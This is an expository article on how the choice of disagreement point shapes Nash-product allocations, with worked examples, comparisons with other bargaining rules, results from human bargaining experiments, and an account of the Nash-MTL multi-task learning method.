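# Choosing the disagreement point when designing Nash-product objectives

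## The Nash product and its disagreement point

The Nash product is a formula for choosing one outcome for several parties who want different things. For each possible outcome, it subtracts each party's baseline from what that party would receive, then multiplies the differences together. The chosen outcome is the one with the highest product. John Nash derived the formula in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) as the solution to a negotiation between two people. Network engineers now use it to divide bandwidth, and machine-learning researchers use it to train a single model on several tasks at once. The baselines together make up the disagreement point. In a negotiation between people, each person's baseline is what they would have if talks failed. An engineered system has no such talks, so its designer has to choose the baselines.

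### Utility, the feasible set and gains

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, with higher numbers for outcomes the party prefers. The party can be a person or a company; in engineering it is often a data connection or a training task. In the theory Nash relied on, a person's choices among gambles determine their utilities except for the zero and unit of the scale. If u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b for any b and any a greater than zero, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. These choices therefore give no basis for comparing one person's utility of 10 with another's.

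An outcome gives each party some utility, so with two parties every outcome is a point on a plane. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities the parties can reach. Theorists usually assume that it is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, justifies this with the example of a couple who cannot agree on whether to go to the park or the movies. They can toss a coin, which gives each of them the average of their utilities from the two outings. The frontier is the part of the feasible set where no party can gain without another losing. At any other point, a Pareto improvement is possible, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

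The disagreement point d is a further list of utilities, d_1 for party 1, d_2 for party 2 and so on. A party's gain at an outcome is its utility there minus its entry in that list, and the Nash product multiplies the gains:

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n)

The Nash product is maximized only over outcomes that leave nobody worse off than at the disagreement point. Without that limit, an outcome where two people each lose 10 would score the same as one where each gains 10, because both products are 100.

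Most software works with the logarithm instead. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, state the problem in this form:

maximize the sum of log(u_i − d_i) over all parties i, subject to u_i > d_i for every i

Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the gains gives the same answer as maximizing their product, because the logarithm is increasing and turns products into sums. Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks*, prove this equivalence and show that the logarithmic version is a convex program with a single solution, which makes it practical to compute.

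The logarithmic form also shows how the baseline affects the outcome. One extra unit of utility for party i adds about 1/(u_i − d_i) to the sum, so a unit adds most when it goes to the party with the smallest gain. As a gain shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so maximizing the sum favors accepting large losses elsewhere to avoid that. Raising d_i reduces party i's gain at every outcome, so the maximizing outcome gives party i more.

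A designer can favor a party by giving its gain more weight, without changing the disagreement point from which gains are measured. The weighted Nash product, which Kıbrıs presents as a way to represent unequal bargaining power, raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying.

### Nash's axioms

Nash did not begin with a product. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should satisfy and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. Later authors usually list four:

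- Pareto efficiency: the solution lies on the frontier, so no alternative helps one party without hurting another.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they receive equal utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change which outcome the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: deleting options that the rule did not select leaves the selection as it was.

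The 1950 paper numbers only three of these as conditions on the solution, because Nash built the scale requirement into the definition of utility.

The proof for two parties starts by setting both baselines to zero and choosing units so that the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, the feasible set would contain the line segment from it to (1, 1), and the product would exceed 1 somewhere on that segment. So the feasible set fits inside a large square that has one side along the line u_1 + u_2 = 2 and is symmetric between the parties. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry and efficiency would force the answer (1, 1). Cutting the square down to the real feasible set removes only points that the rule did not select, so by independence the answer stays at (1, 1).

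### Which changes of scale matter

Measuring party 1's utility in units half the size doubles every figure for party 1, including its baseline. Party 1's gain and the Nash product then double at every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Adding 50 to both party 1's utility and its baseline changes neither the gain nor the product, because the 50 cancels in the subtraction.

Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union during accession. When the candidate's utility equals the tariff rate t, the Union's equals 1 − t, and both get zero if talks fail, the Nash product selects a rate of one half. Doubling the Union's utility leaves the rate unchanged, but replacing the candidate's utility with the square root of t lowers it to one third. Unlike doubling, taking the square root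 changes the curvature of the utility function, which in utility theory represents a candidate more averse to risk, and the Nash product gives such a party less.

Navon and colleagues found scale invariance the least natural axiom for machine learning, but they adopted it deliberately. In their setting, the parties are training tasks, and each task's utility depends on its gradient, the list of numbers describing how the task's error responds to each model parameter. Some tasks have much larger gradients than others, so under a rule sensitive to gradient size, the task with the largest gradient could dominate every update.

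Invariance holds only if the baseline moves with the utility scale. Adding 50 to a party's utilities without changing its baseline is equivalent to lowering the baseline by 50, which can change the answer. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that authors commonly normalize payoffs so that the disagreement point is zero. This is harmless if they have first subtracted each party's real fallback, but setting d = 0 with raw utilities is a substantive decision.

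### Sharing 100 units

Two parties, A and B, can share 100 units of something both value, and each party's utility is the number of units it receives. Utility is therefore transferable, meaning that either party can give some to the other at a one-to-one rate. If they reach no agreement, A has 20 units and B has none, so the disagreement point is (20, 0).

Let A receive x and B receive 100 − x. The gains are x − 20 and 100 − x, and the Nash product is

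(x − 20)(100 − x) = −x² + 120x − 2000

The product's slope is 120 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 60, so A receives 60 and B receives 40. Each gains 40, and the product is 1,600. The table compares this split with its neighbors and also gives each split's product when both baselines are zero.

| Split (A / B) | Product from (20, 0) | Product from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
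| 60 / 40 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 70 / 30 | 1,500 | 2,100 |

Agreement creates 80 units beyond the parties' fallbacks, so the split can be found more quickly by giving each party its fallback plus half of those units. Nash likewise observed that bargainers who can pay each other in money end up with equal money profits.

Both columns have the same 100 units and the same feasible splits. Only the baseline differs, and this difference moves 10 units from B to A. *Bargaining-based Mobile Data Offloading* (2014) states more generally that a player with a higher disagreement value can obtain a larger utility under the Nash solution.

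Changing the disagreement point does not always change the solution, though. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Their fallbacks are the values they place on what they already own, which are 12 for Bill's five objects and 6 for Jack's four. The best trade gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If both fallbacks are set to zero, the objective becomes the product of total values, and every object still ends up with the same owner, for totals of 24 for Bill and 11 for Jack. The solution sits at a corner of the frontier, so a modest change of baseline does not move it. With divisible goods like money or bandwidth, the frontier can be a straight line or a smooth curve with no such corner, and even a small change of baseline can move the solution.

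### A fact about bargainers, or a setting in a design

In Nash's paper nobody chooses the disagreement point. He considered only cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so what each has without cooperation is a fact about the situation. (When one can hurt the other, the disagreement point itself becomes something to fight over, a case Nash took up in 1953 and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) revisits.) Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one bargainer can cause disagreement by refusing. Nobody has to accept less than they would get without an agreement, so a prediction that ignored the disagreement point would be wrong.

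In the training method of Navon and colleagues, the tasks "negotiate" over how to change the model's parameters, and the disagreement point represents no change. But a task cannot refuse an update, so the designer could have chosen another baseline without contradicting anything in the system. The same is true of a program that divides link capacity among connections with a single owner. In both cases, d_i is an input to a calculation, and it describes a real event only if the designer arranges for that.

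Some engineered systems fall between these cases. *Coordination and Bargaining over the Gaussian Interference Channel* (2010) treats two radio users whose signals interfere, and its disagreement point is the pair of data rates they would reach by transmitting without cooperation. Two separately owned transmitters could actually operate this way, so these rates can be measured, but an engineer still chose them as the baseline.

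Bargaining theory gives limited help with that decision. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) aim to predict what rational bargainers will agree to, and they write that such a theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. A designer is in the arbiter's position. Kıbrıs also allows a bargaining rule to be read as a prescription, and on that reading the Nash product can be defended by defending its axioms. But the axioms take the disagreement point as given, so a designer who accepts all four must still choose it.

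The two best-known alternatives to the Nash product also measure gains from the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had, and the egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest gain. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the disagreement point as a fallback for each agent that a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit". In wireless engineering, *Learning Equilibria of a Stochastic Game on Gaussian Interference Channels* (2015) calls choosing it "a major problem". Vartiainen's theoretical paper *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (2007) studies problems with no disagreement outcome and extends Nash's axioms to determine a reference point and a solution together. Engineering work mostly chooses the baseline separately from the axioms.

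### Where the numbers can come from

Designers have drawn the disagreement point from several places:

- Zero: the designer subtracts nothing, so each party's whole utility counts as gain.
- The status quo: each party's baseline is its present position, like the existing tariff in Kıbrıs's accession talks.
- The outcome without cooperation: each party's baseline is what it gets when all act for themselves, which *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) estimates by first training a model's objectives in competition with one another and recording the losses at the resulting equilibrium.
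- A worst acceptable level, or reference level: the designer names a loss that no party should exceed and counts improvement from there, as Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, do with a constant M that they leave "to be determined" as a setting of the algorithm.
- A guaranteed minimum: the system promises each party some amount and counts only what exceeds it, as Yaïche and colleagues do with the minimum data rate a network owes each connection.
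- The maximin payoff: each party's baseline is the most it could secure if everyone else set out to hurt it, one of three options that Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, gives for deriving the point from a game.
- A lottery: the baseline is what each party could expect if one of them, drawn at random, decided alone.

Sometimes one number fits several of these descriptions. *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (2008) calls zero the natural disagreement point for users competing to transmit on a shared channel, because zero is both an equilibrium payoff and the lowest payoff the others can hold a user to. For Navon and colleagues, zero is also the status quo, since a model that does not change improves on no task. In such cases it hardly matters which description the designer uses. Yaïche and colleagues could not rely on a single number, because each connection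 in their network can have a different minimum rate, and they describe the Nash solution as "highly dependent" on the starting point.

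## How much the allocation changes when the disagreement point moves

The effect of moving the disagreement point depends mostly on the shape of the frontier. A straight frontier gives the largest steady response and the simplest formula. Curvature reduces the response, and at a corner the allocation may not change at all.

### When utility is transferable

Suppose n parties share a fixed total T, and each party's utility is the amount it receives. Paying every party its fallback uses up D, the sum of all the baselines, and leaves a surplus of T − D. The gains add up to this surplus however the parties split the total. Numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal: 3 and 5 multiply to 15, while 4 and 4 multiply to 16. The Nash solution therefore gives every party the same gain:

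u_i = d_i + (T − D)/n

Take three parties who share 120 units and have fallbacks of 30, 0 and 0. The surplus is 90, so each gains 30 and they receive 60, 30 and 30. If party 1's fallback rises to 33, the surplus falls to 87 and each gains 29. They now receive 62, 29 and 29. Raising party 1's fallback by 3 therefore adds 2 to its share and takes 1 from each of the others.

With n parties, raising one party's fallback by 1 raises its share by 1 − 1/n and lowers every other share by 1/n. With two parties, the party's share rises by half of any increase in its fallback. With a hundred, its share rises by 99% of the increase, and each other share falls by 1% of it. In a system with many users, an error in one user's fallback is therefore hard to notice from anyone else's allocation.

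Changing every baseline by the same amount has no effect here, because each party's share of the surplus falls by as much as its baseline rises. Two people dividing money get equal shares whether both baselines are 0 or both are −1,000. The difference between two parties' shares always equals the difference between their baselines.

With unequal weights that add up to 1, party i receives its baseline d_i plus its weight times the surplus. Raising d_i by one unit therefore raises its allocation by 1 minus its weight. A party with a large weight gains less from a higher baseline because it already receives most of the surplus.

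The formula fails when its answer falls outside the feasible set. If two parties share 100 and neither can receive less than 0, a baseline of −100 for party 1 and 0 for party 2 already gives party 1 nothing, so lowering party 1's baseline further has no effect. If the baselines add up to more than 100, no split gives both parties at least their baseline, so the Nash product has no solution.

### When the frontier is curved

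On a curved frontier, the price of helping one party changes from point to point. Let s be the steepness of the frontier at some point, meaning the amount party 2 loses when party 1 receives one more unit. A tiny step that gives party 1 an extra e costs party 2 s × e, and it changes the Nash product by

e × (u_2 − d_2) − s × e × (u_1 − d_1)

At the maximum, no small step in either direction can improve the product, so this change must be zero. That gives the condition

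s = (u_2 − d_2)/(u_1 − d_1)

At the solution, the steepness of the frontier equals party 2's gain divided by party 1's. If party 2 gains three times as much as party 1, party 2 would have to give up three units to give party 1 one more.

A quarter circle, u_1² + u_2² = 1 with both utilities at least zero, makes a convenient example. Its steepness at any point is u_1/u_2. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the condition becomes u_1/u_2 = u_2/u_1, so the parties get equal utilities of 0.71 each. Now move the disagreement point to (0.5, 0). The condition becomes

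u_1 × (u_1 − 0.5) = u_2² = 1 − u_1²

which rearranges to 2u_1² − 0.5u_1 − 1 = 0. The positive root is about 0.84, and the outcome is (0.84, 0.54). Party 1's baseline rose by 0.5, its utility rose by about 0.14, and party 2 lost about 0.17. On a straight frontier, party 1 would have gained 0.25. It gains less on the circle because the frontier steepens as the outcome moves in its favor: party 2 gives up 1 unit per unit at the old solution and 1.57 at the new one.

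Differentiating the condition gives the response to a small change. When party 1's baseline rises by one small unit, its utility rises by

1/(2 + k)

where k is party 1's gain multiplied by the proportional rate at which the frontier steepens. A straight frontier has k = 0, so the response is one half, as before. On the quarter circle with d = (0, 0), k is 2 and the response is one quarter. At a corner the steepness jumps, so k is in effect infinite and the response is zero. That is why the trade between Bill and Jack in Nash's example survives a change in their fallbacks.

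The condition depends on the gains only through their ratio, so many disagreement points give the same solution. On the quarter circle, (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−3, −3) all give (0.71, 0.71). In general, moving the disagreement point along the straight line between it and the solution doesn't change the solution.

### Three or more parties

*Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) shows that, under each of the best-known bargaining solutions, a party's final payoff rises when its disagreement payoff rises and the others' stay fixed. Engwerda and Douven (2005), in *On the Sensitivity Matrix of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, derived the matrix that gives the effect of each party's disagreement payoff on every party's final payoff under the Nash solution. Its entries depend on the shape of the frontier around the solution and on the size of the parties'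 gains there. They also proved that when one party's disagreement payoff rises, at least one other party must lose. *Intrinsic Comparative Statics Of A Nash Bargaining Solution* extends the analysis to non-convex feasible sets, provided that a smooth function describes the frontier.

However, raising one party's baseline doesn't always hurt every other party. Suppose a village has 100 hours of labor to divide between a road and a well. Each hour on the road gives one unit of utility to each of parties 1 and 2 only, and each hour on the well gives one unit to party 3 only. With all baselines at zero, the Nash product is largest when the road gets about 66.7 hours. If party 1's baseline rises to 20, the road gets about 70.6 hours. Parties 1 and 2 each gain about 3.9 units, even though party 2's baseline is still zero, and party 3 loses about 3.9.

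### The weights hidden in the product

An extra unit for party i adds about 1/(u_i − d_i) to the sum of logarithms, and at the solution no small feasible change can increase that sum. On a convex feasible set, the Nash solution is therefore also the outcome that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, in which party i has the weight

w_i = 1/(u_i − d_i)

These weights show how much a unit of each party's utility counts at the solution. The designer cannot know them in advance because they depend on the gains there. In the quarter-circle example with d = (0.5, 0), the gains are 0.34 and 0.54, so the weights are about 2.9 and 1.9. A unit for party 1 therefore counts 1.57 times as much as a unit for party 2, whereas the two count equally when both baselines are zero. When a training method uses a Nash product, the same weights determine how strongly each loss affects the model.

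Lowering all the baselines by the same large amount M pushes the weights together. Suppose one party has a utility of 0 and another has a utility of 100. If M is 1,000, their weights are 1/1,000 and 1/1,100, which differ by about 10%. If M is a million, they differ by about 0.01%. The Nash product then ranks outcomes almost exactly as the sum of utilities would, and its preference for spreading gains almost disappears.

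This can happen at ordinary baselines. Suppose two parties share 100 units of a resource, and each unit is worth three units of utility to party 1 and one to party 2. Total utility is largest when party 1 receives everything.

| Both baselines | Resource to party 1 | Utilities (party 1 / party 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 / 50 | 200 |
| −60 | 70 | 210 / 30 | 240 |
| −150 or lower | 100 | 300 / 0 | 300 |

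When the common baseline is −150 or lower, the Nash product and the sum choose the same outcome, and party 2 gets nothing. The result is different when two people divide money that both value one for one. Every split then has the same sum, so the tiny remaining difference in the weights breaks the tie, and the split stays equal however low the baseline goes.

Lowering every baseline by the same amount assumes that the parties' utility scales are comparable, which the theory does not establish. If two parties' baselines fall by different amounts M_1 and M_2, the ratio of their weights approaches 1/M_1 to 1/M_2 as those amounts grow. A party whose baseline drops ten times as far as another's ends up with about a tenth of the other's weight.

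In the extreme case, only one party's baseline falls. On the quarter circle with party 2's baseline at 0, lowering party 1's baseline to −1 moves the outcome to (0.50, 0.87), and lowering it to −10 moves the outcome to about (0.10, 0.995). With party 1's baseline at −10, its gain is between 10 and 11 for every outcome, so the choice of outcome can change that gain by at most a tenth. Party 2's gain can range from zero to one, so maximizing the product comes close to maximizing party 2's gain.

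### Two worldviews and a worst possible outcome

The effect of moving the disagreement point is easy to miss when the baseline sounds neutral, as "the worst that could happen" does. Suppose two moral worldviews have to agree on one of two policies. The global worldview adds up suffering everywhere. The local worldview gives weight to its own community and almost none to disasters elsewhere. Compared with the status quo, policy X is worth 2 to the global worldview and 10 to the local one, and policy Y is worth 4 and 6.

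If the disagreement point is instead the worst possible outcome, it lies 10,000 units below the status quo for the global worldview and only 2 units below it for the local worldview.

| Baseline | Gains from X (global, local) | Product for X | Gains from Y (global, local) | Product for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2, 10 | 20 | 4, 6 | 24 |
| Worst outcome | 10,002, 12 | 120,024 | 10,004, 8 | 80,032 |

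Policy Y has the higher Nash product when gains are measured from the status quo, and X has the higher one when they are measured from the worst outcome, even though neither worldview's preferences change. Measured from the status quo, moving from X to Y doubles the global worldview's gain and cuts the local one's by 40%, so the product rises by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Measured from the worst outcome, the same move raises the global worldview's gain by only 0.02% and cuts the local one's by a third, so the product falls.

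The reversal can happen without a catastrophe. If only the global worldview's baseline falls, the two policies tie at a drop of 1 unit, and X wins at any larger drop. If both baselines fall together, the policies tie at a drop of 2 units each, and X wins beyond that because it has the larger sum, 12 against 10.

When the disagreement point is the worst case, the worse that case is by a worldview's standards, the less the worldview's preferences count in choosing between realistic options. Few designers would adopt that principle if it were stated explicitly. Changing the units doesn't fix the problem, because the Nash product is scale-invariant.

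### Comparison with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Besides the disagreement point, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses each party's best case. Kıbrıs calls this the aspiration payoff, a_i: the most party i could get while everyone else receives at least their baseline. The solution is the point on the frontier where the fraction

(u_i − d_i)/(a_i − d_i)

is the same for every party. With two parties and a straight frontier, this is the Nash solution, so the response to a baseline is the same as well. The two differ once the frontier bends.

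On the quarter circle with d = (0.5, 0), party 1 can get at most 1, and party 2 can get at most 0.87 because party 1 must keep at least 0.5. If each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, that fraction is about 65% and the outcome is (0.83, 0.56). Party 1 does slightly worse than under the Nash product because its higher baseline cuts its largest possible gain from 1 to 0.5, so the same fraction gives it a smaller gain.

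Other rules respond much more or much less to a change in the disagreement point. The egalitarian solution, also known as split-the-surplus, equalizes the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The equal sacrifice solution equalizes how far each party falls short of its best case. Maximizing the plain sum ignores the disagreement point, and Kıbrıs notes that it can therefore leave a party worse off than it would be there. All five rules choose (0.71, 0.71) when the disagreement point is (0, 0).

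| Rule | Outcome on the quarter circle from (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.77, 0.64 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.83, 0.56 |
| Nash product | 0.84, 0.54 |
| Egalitarian (split-the-surplus) | 0.91, 0.41 |

This order matches the one in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002), which models two parties who can spend resources on weapons to improve their fallbacks. Split-the-surplus is the most sensitive to the disagreement point, equal sacrifice is the least, and Kalai–Smorodinsky falls between them. Under equal sacrifice, the disagreement point matters only through its effect on the best outcome each party could get. The paper leaves the Nash solution out of the formal comparison because it was algebraically difficult, but in simulations it behaved more like Kalai–Smorodinsky than like either of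 the other two.

But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not always move less than the Nash solution. Take a frontier made of two straight edges, from (0, 1.5) to (1, 1) and from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0). With d = (0, 0), both rules choose the corner at (1, 1). If party 1's baseline rises to 0.4, the Nash solution stays at the corner, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (1.09, 0.82) because the most each party can gain over the baseline has changed. A designer who wants an allocation that is robust to errors in the baseline has to look at the frontier before choosing a rule.

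*Properties of N-person axiomatic bargaining solutions* identifies a clearer difference when there are more than two parties. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, a party whose baseline rises is the only one to gain, which is not generally true under the Nash product. This can be wasteful, as the village example shows. With all baselines at zero, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each party 50. When party 1's baseline rises to 20, it gives the three parties 60, 50 and 40. But 60 hours of work on the road would also be worth 60 to party 2, so the rule keeps party 2 at 50 only by withholding a benefit that party 2 could have at no loss to the others.

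### How people respond to each other's fallbacks

These formulas describe how a program that maximizes a Nash product responds when the disagreement point moves, but people who bargain over money respond less. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) tested this in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position* with 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen, most of them students.

Each pair bargained over £10. Before bargaining, both participants spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each correctly encoded string added 15 pence to the fallback that participant would receive if the pair failed to agree. One member of each pair usually had shorter strings, so the fallbacks were usually unequal. Both participants knew both fallbacks. In one version of the experiment, they each submitted a single demand simultaneously and got their fallbacks if the demands totalled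 more than £10. In the other, they had two minutes to exchange offers on a screen, without messages.

Theory predicts that an extra pound on a bargainer's own fallback adds 50 pence to their share, and an extra pound on the opponent's takes 50 pence away. Anbarci and Feltovich add the sizes of the two effects, so the predicted combined effect is 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same prediction because the bargainers are splitting a fixed sum, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The table gives the combined effect Anbarci and Feltovich estimated from pairs that reached agreement.

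| Bargaining format | Neither fallback above £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single simultaneous demands | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Two minutes of offers | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Only the last figure, 0.87, is statistically compatible with 1. The right-hand column differs because a bargainer with a fallback above £5 would lose money by accepting an equal split. When neither fallback was above £5, equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the simultaneous version and 42% in the version with offers. When one fallback was above £5, those shares fell to 5% and 8%.

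In the version with offers, the stronger bargainer's fallback averaged 43% of the money and the weaker one's averaged 26%, which would predict a split of about 59 to 41. Those who agreed settled on an average split of 56 to 44, so the stronger bargainer's share fell about 3 percentage points short of the prediction.

Other experiments also found that allocations respond less than predicted. In 2013 Anbarci and Feltovich randomly assigned fallbacks between 5% and 45% of the money. Allocations changed about 40% as much as predicted when participants made simultaneous demands, and about 60% as much when they made offers. Anbarci and Feltovich also review a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, in which pairs bargained face to face and some participants accepted an equal split that paid them well below their own fallback. Participants were not anonymous and had to sign a joint record of the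 agreement, which may have made them more generous.

Risk aversion does not explain the gap, since its standard forms predict a combined effect of 1 or more. Anbarci and Feltovich suggest two explanations, which could both be true. People may care about fairness, and two strangers may settle on an equal split because it is an obvious choice. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) describe a lasting divide between researchers who think the results largely fit game theory and those who think social preferences explain them better.

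The Nash product overstates how much unequal fallbacks affect what two people would agree to, at least in small laboratory bargains where half is an acceptable offer. A designer who uses it to divide something fairly needs a separate reason to raise the share of the person with the better fallback by half the difference in fallbacks, because people in these experiments often chose a smaller increase.

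### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) also asked participants in the United States to judge compromises as outsiders. Participants imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and they picked the "best compromise". Each proposal affected three equal-sized groups, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit by a different amount for each group. The researchers generated thousands of such scenarios and focused on those in which the Nash product and the plain sum favor different proposals.

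In these cases, participants chose the Nash product's proposal in 116 of 216 responses and the sum's proposal in 37 when they had no charts. With charts to help them compare, they chose the Nash proposal in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on the chart.

Moore and colleagues kept the baseline fixed in their study. They write in one note that the disagreement point is one, the lowest utility they allowed, and in another that they assume gains from zero. Their formula multiplies the raw figures, which amounts to a baseline of zero. The figures are savings, so zero means that a group's costs stay as they are. One chart shows each proposal as a box whose volume is the Nash product, and the sides of the box also start from zero.

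Recomputing one of their examples shows how much rests on that choice. The proposals cut the cost of a visit, in dollars, by these amounts:

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product from 0 | Product from −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 | 77,841 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 531,991 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 531,441 |

With a baseline of zero, proposal three has the highest Nash product by a wide margin. If each group's visits would become $30 more expensive without an agreement, the natural baseline is −30, and proposal two narrowly leads. At −100, proposal two leads clearly, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. The survey is good evidence that people prefer the product to the sum when they measure gains from the present situation. Moore and colleagues did not vary what would happen if no proposal went ahead, so their results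 don't show whether people's choices would shift with the baseline as the Nash product's ranking does.

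## Zero as the disagreement point

Zero works as a baseline when it represents a possible outcome that leaves a party with nothing from the arrangement. For example, an heir can inherit nothing, a connection can carry no data, and a training step can leave a model unchanged. Zero causes problems when it is only the point where a rating scale begins.

### Dividing goods and bandwidth

Fair division researchers call the product of raw utilities Nash welfare. They use it to divide goods among people who have no prior claim to them, so each person's baseline is an empty bundle. Existing wealth doesn't count, so a rich heir and a poor heir both have a baseline of zero.

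With goods that can be split finely, this baseline gives everyone a guarantee. Let u* be the outcome with the largest product. Then every other feasible outcome u satisfies

sum of (u_i − u*_i)/u*_i ≤ 0

No alternative has percentage gains that add up to more than its percentage losses. Consider the alternative that gives party 1 everything, which party 1 values at V. Each of the other n − 1 parties loses 100%, so party 1 can gain at most (n − 1) × 100%. Its share u*_1 must then be worth at least V/n, and the same holds for every other party. This guarantee can fail when the disagreement point isn't zero. With baselines of 20 and 0, party B got only 40 of the 100 units it was sharing with A, which is less than half.

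Network engineers call the same condition proportional fairness. Suppose two links in a row can each carry 90 units of data per second. Connection A needs both links, while B and C need one each. The total is largest when A gets nothing and B and C get 90 each. Proportional fairness gives A 30 and the others 60 each, and maximizing the smallest rate gives everyone 45. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (Ban and Ji, 2024) presents all three as settings of one formula and adapts it from networking to machine learning.

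### How Nash-MTL chooses an update

Nash-MTL, the method that Navon and colleagues designed for training one model on several tasks, also starts from zero. Each task has a loss, a number that measures its error. At every training step, the method does the following:

1. It computes each task's gradient g_i.
2. It considers every update Δθ to the model's parameters up to a fixed length.
3. It sets each task's utility to g_i · Δθ, the sum of the products of matching entries. For a small step, this is approximately proportional to the fall in the task's loss.
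4. It takes "no update" as the disagreement point, which gives every task a utility of exactly zero.
5. It picks the update that maximizes the sum of log(g_i · Δθ).

Lengthening an update raises every utility in the same proportion, so the best update has the maximum length and only its direction remains to be found. At the best direction, the gradient of the objective must point the same way as the update, because otherwise turning the update slightly would improve the objective. That gradient is the sum of g_i/(g_i · Δθ). Apart from its length, the update is therefore a weighted sum of the task gradients, with weights

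α_i = 1/(g_i · Δθ)

These are the weights 1/(u_i − d_i) with d_i = 0. Writing Δθ as the sum of α_j g_j turns the condition into one equation per task:

g_i · (α_1 g_1 + … + α_K g_K) = 1/α_i

If G is the matrix whose columns are the K gradients, the system is GᵀGα = 1/α, where 1/α means the reciprocal of each entry. Navon and colleagues assume that no gradient is a linear combination of the others until the model reaches a point where no small update can help every task.

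If two tasks have orthogonal gradients g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (0, 10), their dot product is zero, so the equations become α_1 = 1/α_1 and 100α_2 = 1/α_2. The weights are 1 and 0.1, and the update is (1, 1). Each task contributes equally to the update, although one gradient is ten times as long. The table compares this update with others of the same length.

| Rule | Update, scaled to length 1 | Task 1's gain | Task 2's gain |
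|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | (0.10, 1.00) | 0.10 | 9.95 |
| Nash product, both baselines 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 7.07 |
| Largest minimum gain | (1.00, 0.10) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nash product, both baselines −10 | (0.19, 0.98) | 0.19 | 9.82 |

The update in the last row was chosen by measuring gains from −10, but its utilities are listed relative to zero, like those in the other rows. Lowering both baselines to −10 brings back most of the imbalance that Nash-MTL is meant to remove. An update of length 1 can raise task 2's loss by at most 10 and task 1's by at most 1, so −10 is the worst possible outcome for task 2 but an impossible one for task 1. Setting each baseline to that task's own worst case, −1 for task 1 and −10 for task 2, returns the update to (0.71, 0.71).

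When tasks conflict, the equations raise their weights to compensate. If two gradients of length 1 are perpendicular, both weights are 1, and if they point 120 degrees apart, both weights rise to about 1.41.

In Nash-MTL, zero means no update from the current parameters, so the disagreement point changes after each step. The method therefore maximizes the product of the tasks' gains in each step, not the product of their gains since training began. A task's past improvement does not by itself reduce its weight.

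When no update can help every task, the disagreement point is the best that all the tasks can agree on, and bargaining should stop. But the update given by solving GᵀGα = 1/α doesn't shrink as the model approaches such a point. Its squared length is the sum of α_i × (1/α_i), which equals the number of tasks K, so its length is always √K. Navon and colleagues handle this in their convergence proof by making the step size fall as the weights grow. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) proves convergence for any update that hurts no task and whose weights add up to one. Nash-MTL's update gives every task a positive gain, so it meets both conditions once its weights are rescaled.

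### The QM9 benchmark

In 2022, Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 molecules, by training one model to predict 11 chemical properties. The score is the average percentage by which the shared model's errors exceed those of models trained on one property each, so lower is better. Nash-MTL scored 62.0%, the best of ten methods. IMTL-G, which looks for an update that makes the same angle with every gradient, was second at 77.2%, and minimizing the sum of the losses scored 177.6%.

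Summing the logarithms of the losses scored 77.8%, close behind IMTL-G. This method resembles a Nash product, but a loss of zero is a perfect score rather than the disagreement point. It divides each task's gradient by the task's current loss, so a task counts for more as its loss shrinks.

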